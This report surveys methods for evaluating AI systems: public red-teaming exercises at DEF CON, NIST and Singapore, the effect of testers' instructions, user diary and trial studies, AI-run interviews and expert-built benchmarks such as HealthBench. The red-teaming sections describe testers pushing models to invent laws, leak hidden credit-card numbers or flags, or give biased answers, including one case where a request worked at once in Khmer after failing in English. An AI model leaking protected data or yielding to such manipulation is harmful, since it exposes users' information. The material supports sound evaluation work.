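The first public red-teaming event for commercial language models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with eight models. They could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to invent a US law, make a mistake in arithmetic or reveal a hidden credit card number. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes and graders accepted 2,702. The acceptance rate was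 therefore 42%, although the slides give 45.39%.

The most useful finding was that people who aren't attacking a model may still steer it toward the answer they want to hear. According to the organizers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), people often mention their preferences or personal details to give a model context, which may unintentionally have this effect. The organizers also found that models usually matched the tone of aggressive users without making them more extreme.

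The results could not fairly rank the eight models because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra layers of protection.

Participants also spread their effort unevenly. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, while the challenge on false information about citizens' rights, a more serious problem, attracted 275. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that people had 50 minutes for the 21 tasks, and this time limit may have encouraged them to choose quick ones. An organizer who needs every topic covered has to assign topics or award more points for neglected ones. DEF CON's 2024 event, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called "less flashy and more procedural", tried to simulate a realistic evaluation.

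The pilot of NIST's ARIA program included a two-round exercise in the US in the fall of 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enroll in the online qualifier, and 457 people did. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and TV guide. Spoilers are a safe stand-in for information that a system should withhold, because they do little harm.

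The 30 highest scorers were invited to the second round in October, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held in Arlington, Virginia. In two teams, they tested office software from four companies for six categories of risk taken from a NIST framework. They also assessed whether the framework was useful for guiding tests. One of the 30, who has a humanities PhD, wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that developers now have to worry about people with rhetorical skill as well as technical attackers. Choosing the top scorers produced a capable group from varied backgrounds, but the second round was therefore no longer open to the public.

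The testers' report never came out. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the same participant says the report documented the vulnerabilities the testers had found, and hints that it stayed unpublished because of the change of US administration in January 2025. *Wired* ran a story about the work that August. Kennedy and colleagues describe the event's design but do not give failure counts or name the government partner. Outsiders therefore have to rely on journalists and participants for much of what they know about the findings. Organizers can reduce the risk of findings going unpublished by getting every partner to agree in writing, before testing starts, on who may publish the results and when.

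### Singapore's nine-country challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published much more about its own exercise, which it ran in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The exercise examined cultural bias in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) includes the testers' instructions, the scoring rules and a list of limitations.

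The organizers settled the scope with the testers at two online workshops, where experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology contributed examples of bias from their own countries, then voted on the most important categories. The starting list drew on BBQ, the US test of social bias. Indian participants added caste, which BBQ doesn't cover. South Koreans gave priority to physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants wanted to test for bias against the young, because people there tend to respect older people more.

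In November, 54 experts came to Singapore for the in-person challenge, and in December 308 people from seven countries took part online. Each country's team in Singapore tested three of four models, which the organizers identified only by codenames. The organizers asked testers to behave like ordinary users, not hackers. For example, a tester could pose as an employee asking how to raise concerns with the boss about a new coworker who might soon be pregnant, but could not simply order the model to write a sexist story.

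The in-person testers flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 (60%). The online testers flagged 3,104, and annotators accepted 1,887 (61%). IMDA concludes that cultural bias is not uncommon in everyday use. The exercise shows that everyday requests can produce biased answers, but not how often, because the testers were looking for bias and the organizers had coached them on where to find it.

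The scoring rules also shaped the results. Testers earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points with two prompts, one point with three and none with more. IMDA wanted short examples that it could turn into a benchmark, and 86% of the accepted in-person examples used a single prompt. Because the scoring rewarded testers for using fewer prompts, this figure is weak evidence of how models behave in longer conversations.

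### Deciding that a failure counts

For the in-person challenge, IMDA staff graded the English responses, and one annotator from each country graded those in its own language. They accepted 49% of the flagged responses in English and 67% in the regional languages. IMDA interprets this gap as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that testers' language skills affected the result. Differences between graders may also have contributed. Testers entered some of the same prompts in both languages, and comparing those pairs under one grading standard would provide stronger evidence.

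IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged the answer as too narrow, but many people in India do look for a partner from their own region, and IMDA doubts that the answer should have been penalised. Some testers forced a model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have named whichever group came first, and the testers could have checked this by reversing the order. Several annotators would have preferred a scale to a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful".

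More than one annotator should grade each response, as IMDA suggests for regional languages. The grading guide should include borderline cases, which organizers can collect in a trial run. Organizers should report disputed cases separately. Singapore's in-person results list only 17 disputes among 2,209 responses, but this is weak evidence of agreement because each language had so few annotators.

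Some failures can be identified without such judgment. Singapore's 2026 exercise brought together more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to test whether simulated apps would leak protected data. Each app held a secret piece of text, called a flag, and a tester succeeded by obtaining it through permitted means. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives early observations, with a full report planned for later in the year. Simple requests defeated weakly protected apps, and the same request could fail once and work the next time. One tester needed more than an hour to get a flag in English but got it from the same app immediately in Khmer, though one case can't show how large the language gap is.

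Hidden flags work well for testing privacy and security, but they can't show whether an answer is insulting. Organizers who want to simplify grading may end up testing only for harms that are easy to grade.

### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, examples, definitions of harm, time limits and rewards. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others gave a detailed list of harms. Two exercises could be described as testing the same system for the same kind of harm even if their instructions had almost nothing in common.

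The researchers then tested how much this matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had an AI model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model acted as the tester and produced 100 attempts from each version, which the researchers ran against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, and another AI model judged whether each had succeeded.

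| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Naming a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Naming a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Naming one specific harm | 17.3% |

The higher success rate when instructions named one specific harm came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. When Feffer and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, short instructions led to more success than long ones. The kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as the choice of target model (1.31). A report may therefore find few privacy failures because of what the organizers asked testers to look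 for.

The results for examples and definitions are less certain. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but whether a version had examples or a definition depended on which of the five original texts it came from, so something else about those texts could explain the difference. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

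All the testers in the experiment were AI models, so any effect on people is an inference. It is reasonable in general, because earlier research found that instructions and examples change how people do open-ended tasks, but the individual effects may not carry over. For instance, Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may make a model refuse, and a human volunteer is unlikely to refuse for that reason. People can also ask the organizer what an instruction means. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

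Even if the effects carry over, an organizer shouldn't choose instructions just to get the most successes. Leaving out the definition of harm might produce more flagged responses, but annotators would have no agreed standard for judging them. Examples might lead testers to find the same fault repeatedly. An organizer can give examples to only half the testers, compare what the two groups find, and publish both sets of instructions with the results.

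### Success rates and harm in use

At DEF CON, graders accepted 42% of the conversations that participants submitted, or 15% of all the conversations they had. The Singapore success rates are like the 42% figure in that they cover only responses that testers had already flagged. IMDA's report wrongly states that 55.6% of all prompts about race, religion and ethnicity in the English challenge led to a success, when the figure is the share of flagged responses that annotators accepted.

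These percentages don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because testers try to cause failures, earn points for doing so, and return to whatever worked before. Schwartz and colleagues therefore pair red teaming, which finds failures, with field testing, which can show to what extent those failures occur in regular use.

The success rate in adversarial testing can be far higher than the error rate in ordinary use. Suppose 40 claimants spend an afternoon trying to get wrong deadlines out of the council's benefits chatbot. They flag 200 conversations, and advisers confirm 120 of them, a success rate of 60%. Most of the errors concern backdated claims, which come up in one ordinary conversation in 500. If the chatbot gets half of those wrong, the error affects one conversation in 1,000, or about 50 claimants in a year with 50,000 conversations. The council should fix the fault, but it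 would be wrong to tell the public that the chatbot fails 60% of the time.

A low success rate does not guarantee safety either. The testers may have run out of time, or none of them may have had a backdated claim.

### Looking after the testers

People who try to produce harmful text will have to read some of it. Schwartz and colleagues say that organizers need psychological safeguards in place before anyone enrolls. Automating the tests moves this exposure from testers to reviewers. Feffer and colleagues used AI testers, but the researchers who checked the output still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

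Public exercises recruit people for their experience of the harm being tested, which can also make the testing harder on them. Someone who has faced caste prejudice is well qualified to recognize it in a chatbot's answer, but may find an afternoon of testing for it much harder than a colleague who hasn't faced it would. Ren and colleagues found that vulnerable red teamers were also marginalized within their organizations.

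Before people sign up, an organizer can describe the worst material they are likely to see and let them exclude topics. During the event, testers need breaks, someone to talk to and a way to stop without losing their pay. Scoring can also affect their wellbeing. Singapore gave five bonus points for every five successes within one category of bias, which helped it collect enough examples but also rewarded people for continuing with a subject that might be upsetting them. Organizers could cap bonuses for distressing topics, or let testers earn the same points elsewhere.

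### The charge of security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an earlier survey by Feffer and others, is subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" Security theater makes people feel safer without making them much safer. By 2024, politicians and companies were relying heavily on red teaming, and a US executive order on AI had mentioned it eight times. The survey found little agreement on how to do it. Without clear goals and reporting standards, a company can run almost any exercise and announce that it has red-teamed its model, and outsiders can't tell what the exercise involved.

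Kennedy and colleagues accept that red teaming "is not a silver bullet", but say that public exercises address two of the criticisms, that in-house teams are too narrow and that general lists of harms are too vague. Recruiting from a whole country brings in people who know its norms, and a public partner can give civil society more say in what gets tested. They add that smaller companies can get testing they couldn't otherwise afford.

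Singapore's exercise supports both points in the reply. Its testers added caste, which a US benchmark lacked, and recognized bias that outsiders would probably have missed. But the reply is mostly about who does the testing, and the charge of theater is also about what happens afterwards. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) said that the DEF CON organizers would give companies the data so that they could improve their models. Receiving the data doesn't oblige companies to use it, and the CAMLIS testers could not be sure their report would be published.

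An organizer can answer the criticism by tracking each fault after the event. The council could publish a list of the confirmed errors in its benefits chatbot, with the name of the person responsible for fixing each one and a deadline. Six months later, it could invite some of the same claimants to test the chatbot again, along with new ones who don't know what the first group found.

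## Studying how people use a system

Public testers might discover that the council's chatbot gets backdated claims wrong, but they can't show what happens when a real claimant asks about one. The claimant might spot the mistake and ring an adviser, or might lose three weeks' rent. To find out, evaluators have to study people who are using the system for their own purposes.

### Ways to study use

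In a diary study, people write a short entry each time they use a system, usually for a few weeks. A claimant might record the question, the chatbot's answer and what happened next, such as a call to the landlord. Diaries capture details that people would forget before an interview. But keeping a diary takes patience, and it may make people more alert to mistakes.

Donated conversations show exactly what the person and the model wrote. WildChat is a large public collection of real conversations, and ShareLM is a browser plugin that lets people choose which of their chats to share with researchers. Like other chat logs, donated conversations usually don't show what happened afterwards.

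AI companies store far more conversations than users donate to researchers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR study its usage data. Its system gives them a description of each group of similar conversations and the number of conversations in it, and leaves out groups that are too small. This protects users' privacy, but the researchers can't read the conversations behind a puzzling result.

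Interviews are better for learning people's reasons, though people don't always describe their own behavior accurately. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed professionals about their work, 65% said AI mainly collaborated with them on tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. The two samples contained different people, and some users may have edited Claude's work after the chat ended, so the gap doesn't prove that the interviewees were wrong.

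A researcher who watches people at work can see habits too routine for anyone to mention, such as recruiters reading a chatbot's summary of an application and never opening the application itself. Observation can also include people who don't use the system themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctor takes clinical notes with a language model. But one observer can follow only a few people, and they may behave differently when watched, especially if they think their manager will see the observer's notes.

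In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the system or do without it. The groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference in results is good evidence of the system's effect. To compare results fairly, researchers often have to set the tasks themselves, which makes the use less natural.

### The MonitrLLM pilot

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) combines a diary with donated conversations. Its browser extension has a short form for reporting a ChatGPT conversation. The user describes the conversation, its purpose and how it went, rates it from 1 to 5, and pastes in a link. The software then retrieves the full transcript and stores it with the answers.

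Twenty-six students at a university in the northeastern United States used the extension for two weeks. The researchers asked them to report conversations worth reflecting on, good or bad, and encouraged them to submit at least one a day. They sent in 206 reports, but some of the links had stopped working, which left 194 reports from 25 students.

Two researchers coded every conversation. They read the student's purpose and comments before the transcript, and counted a conversation as a failure only if the comments or rating showed that the student had not achieved their goal.

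The average rating was 4.19, and 80% of conversations got a 4 or 5. Yet 45 of the 194 conversations (23%) had failed. The failed conversations had an average rating of 3.02, which means many students gave a middling score to a conversation that hadn't done what they wanted.

| Main problem | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| The student was dissatisfied for no clear reason | 11 | 3.18 |
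| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| The answer contained false information | 7 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT refused or lacked the ability | 1 | 4.00 |
| The answer lacked adequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |

Students rated conversations with false information higher than those in which ChatGPT misunderstood the request, although a false fact in an essay can do more harm than losing ten minutes to a misunderstanding. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that some students had noticed only part of the error.

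One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The transcript looked like a long, productive session. Only the student's comment revealed that the answers were wrong "about 10% of the time", including some of the citations. Another student asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources. The transcript listed 25, but the student found only four useful.

Linking the three records still can't reveal a mistake that the student missed. A student who handed in a false citation without checking it would have reported a success, so seven is the minimum number of conversations with false information.

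### Why longer conversations failed more often

About 60% of the conversations included at least one follow-up prompt. Of those conversations, 30% failed, compared with 12% of single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation, which a company might take as engagement, may be a sign of difficulty.

Failure in the pilot is at least as likely to have lengthened conversations as to have resulted from their length, because a bad first answer gives people a reason to try again. Hard tasks may also both take more messages and fail more often. In coding and debugging, 80% of conversations had follow-ups and 32% failed, while in planning and advice, 69% had follow-ups but only about 12% failed. The pilot therefore gives no grounds for saying that longer conversations cause failure, and a company that limited everyone to one message would eliminate long failed conversations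 without solving users' problems.

The 23% is also a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students. The students chose which conversations to report, and may have favored irritating ones or quick ones that were easy to write up. The researchers had also told them to leave out anything sensitive. With only 25 students, a few people with difficult coding projects could have affected the results a lot. Ojewale and colleagues propose comparing voluntary reports with a random sample of conversations to see how much the choice matters. They also acknowledge that they wrote the form and the failure categories themselves, although they want communities to decide what counts as success.

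### A randomized trial of medical advice

The students' reports can't show whether they would have done better without ChatGPT. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomized study that tested the same question for medical decisions.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a persistent headache. The scenarios included irrelevant details, as a real patient's account would. The doctors revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

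The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which can search the internet). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. In each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as a correct answer if at least one was relevant.

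When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

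The transcripts show two points at which information was lost.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of these 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

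The second loss occurred when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, which was hardly better. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

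Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

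Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without a model, so the comparison is fairly strong evidence about these tasks. It is weaker evidence about real illness because the participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. A person in pain would know more about the symptoms and care more about the answer, but might also be too frightened to describe them well.

The three models are also far behind those of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them will too. A model that asked more questions might prevent much of the first loss. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with people to find out.

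### Interviews conducted by AI

Most interview studies are small because interviewing takes time. Anthropic has tried to remove this limit by having Claude ask the questions. In a 2025 test, Claude drafted an interview plan for researchers to edit, interviewed 1,250 professionals by text for 10 to 15 minutes each, and helped analyze the transcripts.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to an interview during one week in December 2025. It interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries, in 70 languages. A post on the blog benn compares the project with a World Bank study of poverty, for which almost 400 people spent two years interviewing 60,000 people in 23 countries.

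The main benefit of this size is that researchers can compare groups. Around 2,000 interviewees lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, where 18% expressed no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. A study of 40 people with the same geographical mix would have included one person from Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews to compare occupations, and finds that people whose work is more exposed to AI worry more about job losses.

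The 67% who viewed AI positively came from a sample of only Claude users, who, as Anthropic acknowledges, had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The interviewer also asked about their hopes before asking about developments that would go against those hopes, which may have made the answers more positive.

### What a human interviewer adds

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that an AI interviewer can collect qualitative data but can't do qualitative research. A good interviewer notices tone and demeanor, adjusts the questions in response, and thinks about how their own background affects what people say. Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer who did too.

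Human interviewers also learn from the people they meet. World Bank researchers in Uzbekistan wrote that they felt a sympathy with participants that they had not felt in any earlier study. An evaluator who spends an hour with a claimant facing eviction may think of questions that wouldn't occur to someone reading a summary of 2,000 transcripts.

Researchers can more easily test whether AI interviewers get worse answers. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small open model. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with the human's 14, and got 65% more text. Raters found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points on a five-point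 scale. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a person did.

An interviewer can ask many questions and still get shallow answers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 15 participants' interviews with a voice interviewer based on a version of GPT-4o. It asked participants to expand on an answer in only 4.9% of its turns. It was told to ask one question at a time, but 29% of the turns that contained a question had more than one, and participants often answered only the first. They felt less social pressure than they would have with a person, but gave shallower answers. A newer model with better instructions might avoid some of these faults.

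Participants in other studies had similar complaints. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 19 of 66 respondents said the questions were too generic, and 19 said the interviewer wasn't sensitive enough to their answers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) found that repetitive questioning was the most common cause of a bad experience, and that people who felt uncomfortable often didn't tell the interviewer but reported it in a survey afterwards.

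In Anthropic's 2025 test, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. As with the students' ratings of ChatGPT, a high score can hide failures, because someone can enjoy an interview without ever getting to the most important thing they had to say.

### The developer's interest

Anthropic had a stake in the answers. It chose the questions and used its own model, Claude, to ask them, classify the answers and pick out quotations. It uses the responses to improve its models and services, which gives it a reason to want honest complaints, but it also benefits from good publicity. The published results do include unwelcome findings. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 27% of participants, and 19% said AI had not delivered what they hoped for.

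The company's role may also affect who takes part and what they say. In Anthropic's survey of the US public, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. People who distrust a company seem less likely to accept its invitation, and those who accept may be more polite about AI when an AI asks the questions.

Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic released all the transcripts from the 2025 test, so other researchers can classify the answers themselves. Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not publish the instructions Claude used to write follow-up questions in the larger study. Without them, it is hard to tell whether Claude was steering people toward particular topics.

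The council could use AI to interview 2,000 claimants, preferably with a model from a company that didn't supply the chatbot. It could publish the AI's full instructions and have an independent person interview another 30 claimants, chosen at random from the same list. If those 30 often mention a problem that rarely appears in the 2,000 transcripts, the council should revise the AI's questions before relying on its results.

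## Tests designed by professionals for their own field

A welfare-rights adviser would notice if a council chatbot's advice left out a right of appeal, which a claimant might miss. When professionals design tests, they turn this kind of knowledge into tasks and scoring rules that other people, or an automated judge, can apply to thousands of answers.

### From a profession's standards to a test

Builders begin by choosing tasks that come up in the job. For its *Healthcare & Medical Index*, the testing company Artificial Analysis picks existing benchmarks that resemble common tasks in O*NET, a US classification of occupations. Builders can also use past cases with the names removed, as in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases. Past cases are realistic, but they leave out people who never reached a professional.

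Practitioners then write the criteria for a good answer and give each one a weight. At least two practitioners should independently apply the criteria to the same answers. If they often disagree, either the wording is unclear or the profession has no settled view. Finally, they revise the criteria after reading the models' answers, because a model may make mistakes that no trained person would make or think to list.

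The weights need justification as much as the criteria do. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench, the best-known medical test of this kind, for giving no clear rationale for ranking one point above another. Artificial Analysis bases its weights on how often a capability appears across the tasks, which others can at least check. But frequency is a poor guide to importance in medicine, where the rarest cases can be the most urgent.

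### A weighted score worked by hand

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, assigns each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an independent version of the test, explains the method using the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

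Suppose two models answer her. Reply A covers everything but refers to a blood-test result she never mentioned. Reply B invents nothing but ignores her fear of needles and doesn't tell her to consult her doctor about the dose.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says how to monitor her safety | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
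| Tells her to consult a professional about dosing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **12** |

The positive points add up to 22, so Reply A, which contains the invented blood test, scores 14/22 (64%) and Reply B scores 12/22 (55%). Even with HealthBench's largest penalty, 10 points, the two replies would only tie.

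Practitioners who find that result unacceptable can make some criteria mandatory for passing, as Johnson and colleagues did with all seven criteria for the guide cane. *ClinConsensus* moves in this direction by requiring an answer to cover a minimum number of a case's 30 criteria.

### Medicine: HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. The conversations resemble real use but are not a sample of it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some are synthetic, others come from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

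About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% communication, so a doctor who sends a short, correct reply would miss a lot of points. This may partly explain why physicians working without AI scored only 13%. With help from models from April 2025, they scored 48%, and the models alone scored 49%.

OpenAI also had physicians check whether replies met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. But OpenAI had chosen these criteria because physicians broadly supported them, so agreement on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations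 could well be lower.

Removing the harshest and most lenient graders would hardly reduce disagreement, since differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain.

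A test builder could add the missing facts to the conversation. That would defeat the purpose of any item that tests whether a model asks for them, so for those items it is better to make the criterion more specific, for example by changing "seeks context" to "asks how long the fever has lasted". Neither fix would remove most of the disagreement, because missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in it. Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the rest. Nearly all the cases had just two graders, so adding more would at least show which cases divided graders almost evenly.

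GPT-4.1 does the routine grading, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model too, and Girish Nadkarni of the Icahn School of Medicine warned in HealthDay's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* that this "may hide errors shared by both model and grader".

Using a different grader can also change the scores. Inspect Evals reran parts of HealthBench on 250 conversations, with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as judge. OpenAI's o3 model scored 50.5%, down from 60% in the original results. On a set of especially hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, up from 2%. The small sample and differences in settings may have contributed to these changes, but anyone quoting a HealthBench score should say which model graded it.

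HealthBench Professional, the successor, tests work that clinicians do. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the scores at the product's launch:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI made both the clinical product and the benchmark, and The Decoder questions how much of the product's 11-point gain comes from the product itself and how much from the way the benchmark is built.

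OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports a comparison of physicians' and models' answers that doesn't depend on a rubric total. Physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then rated these answers alongside those of several models, 3,500 responses in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians'. This is stronger evidence than a rubric score that the models write good answers by doctors' standards, but it doesn't show what patients do with those answers. In the randomized study of medical advice, people often failed to benefit from models that did well when tested alone.

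### Expert opinion or published guidelines

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarizes Kenyan critics' objections to HealthBench. The critics say it relies on doctors' opinions when stronger evidence exists, neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western medical practice. They proposed building the criteria from clinical guidelines instead, but did not run a test of their own.

Opinion and guidelines conflict less often than this suggests, at least in HealthBench Professional. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used an AI model, with some manual checking, to compare the test's 985 clinical criteria with authoritative guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported 881 criteria (89%, or 86% after allowing for errors in the check), contradicted 28 and did not address 67. A builder could use the same check to decide which criteria the experts should review again.

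Tests based on clinical guidelines can still be a poor fit for some countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) uses the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and acknowledges that both mainly reflect rich countries' health systems. Clinics elsewhere may lack the scanner or drug that a guideline recommends. Local clinicians can adapt an existing test, as they did to produce *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version.

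### Education: experts who arrive late and leave early

Few professional tests have OpenAI's budget. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 12 weeks a researcher spent in 2025 embedded in a team of three developers at a US university. The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching, for a center whose consultants already gave such advice in person.

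The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up the idea because recording could have damaged the trust between consultants and instructors. They then staged four conversations, but these took a lot of editing and didn't sound like chats with a bot. Finally, they built a simulated instructor for the consultants to advise by text. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 conversations, though one found the simulator's problems so repetitive that they could do only two or three at a time.

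That was too little to train a model, so the team had AI generate 1,000 more conversations in the same style. Nobody checked these directly. The team had also planned to use the experts' conversations as a standard for evaluation. Unless the developers set some of those conversations aside, they would have been testing the chatbot against examples that had shaped its training.

The team started on the criteria only after generating the training data. The developers drafted them from advice they found online, realized they were generic, and invited experts to improve them in three workshops of an hour and a half. Two experts attended each workshop, for a total of nine hours of expert time.

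The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. Some struggled to remember that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot. When the experts disagreed with the judge, they could reword a criterion but couldn't see whether the new wording changed the score, so most of their changes were small. One expert asked for live rescoring, and another wanted to see the criteria beforehand.

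The experts were then supposed to rate the chatbot's answers, but reading whole conversations and justifying every score was tedious. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that they had learned how the experts thought. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human rankings, which by then were largely the developers' own.

The developers also looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model. The technical lead thought a criterion might not matter if nearly every answer got full marks on it. Dropping such criteria makes sense for comparing two models, but it could remove a basic safeguard. Even if both models protect an instructor's confidentiality today, the team would still want to know if the next version stopped doing so.

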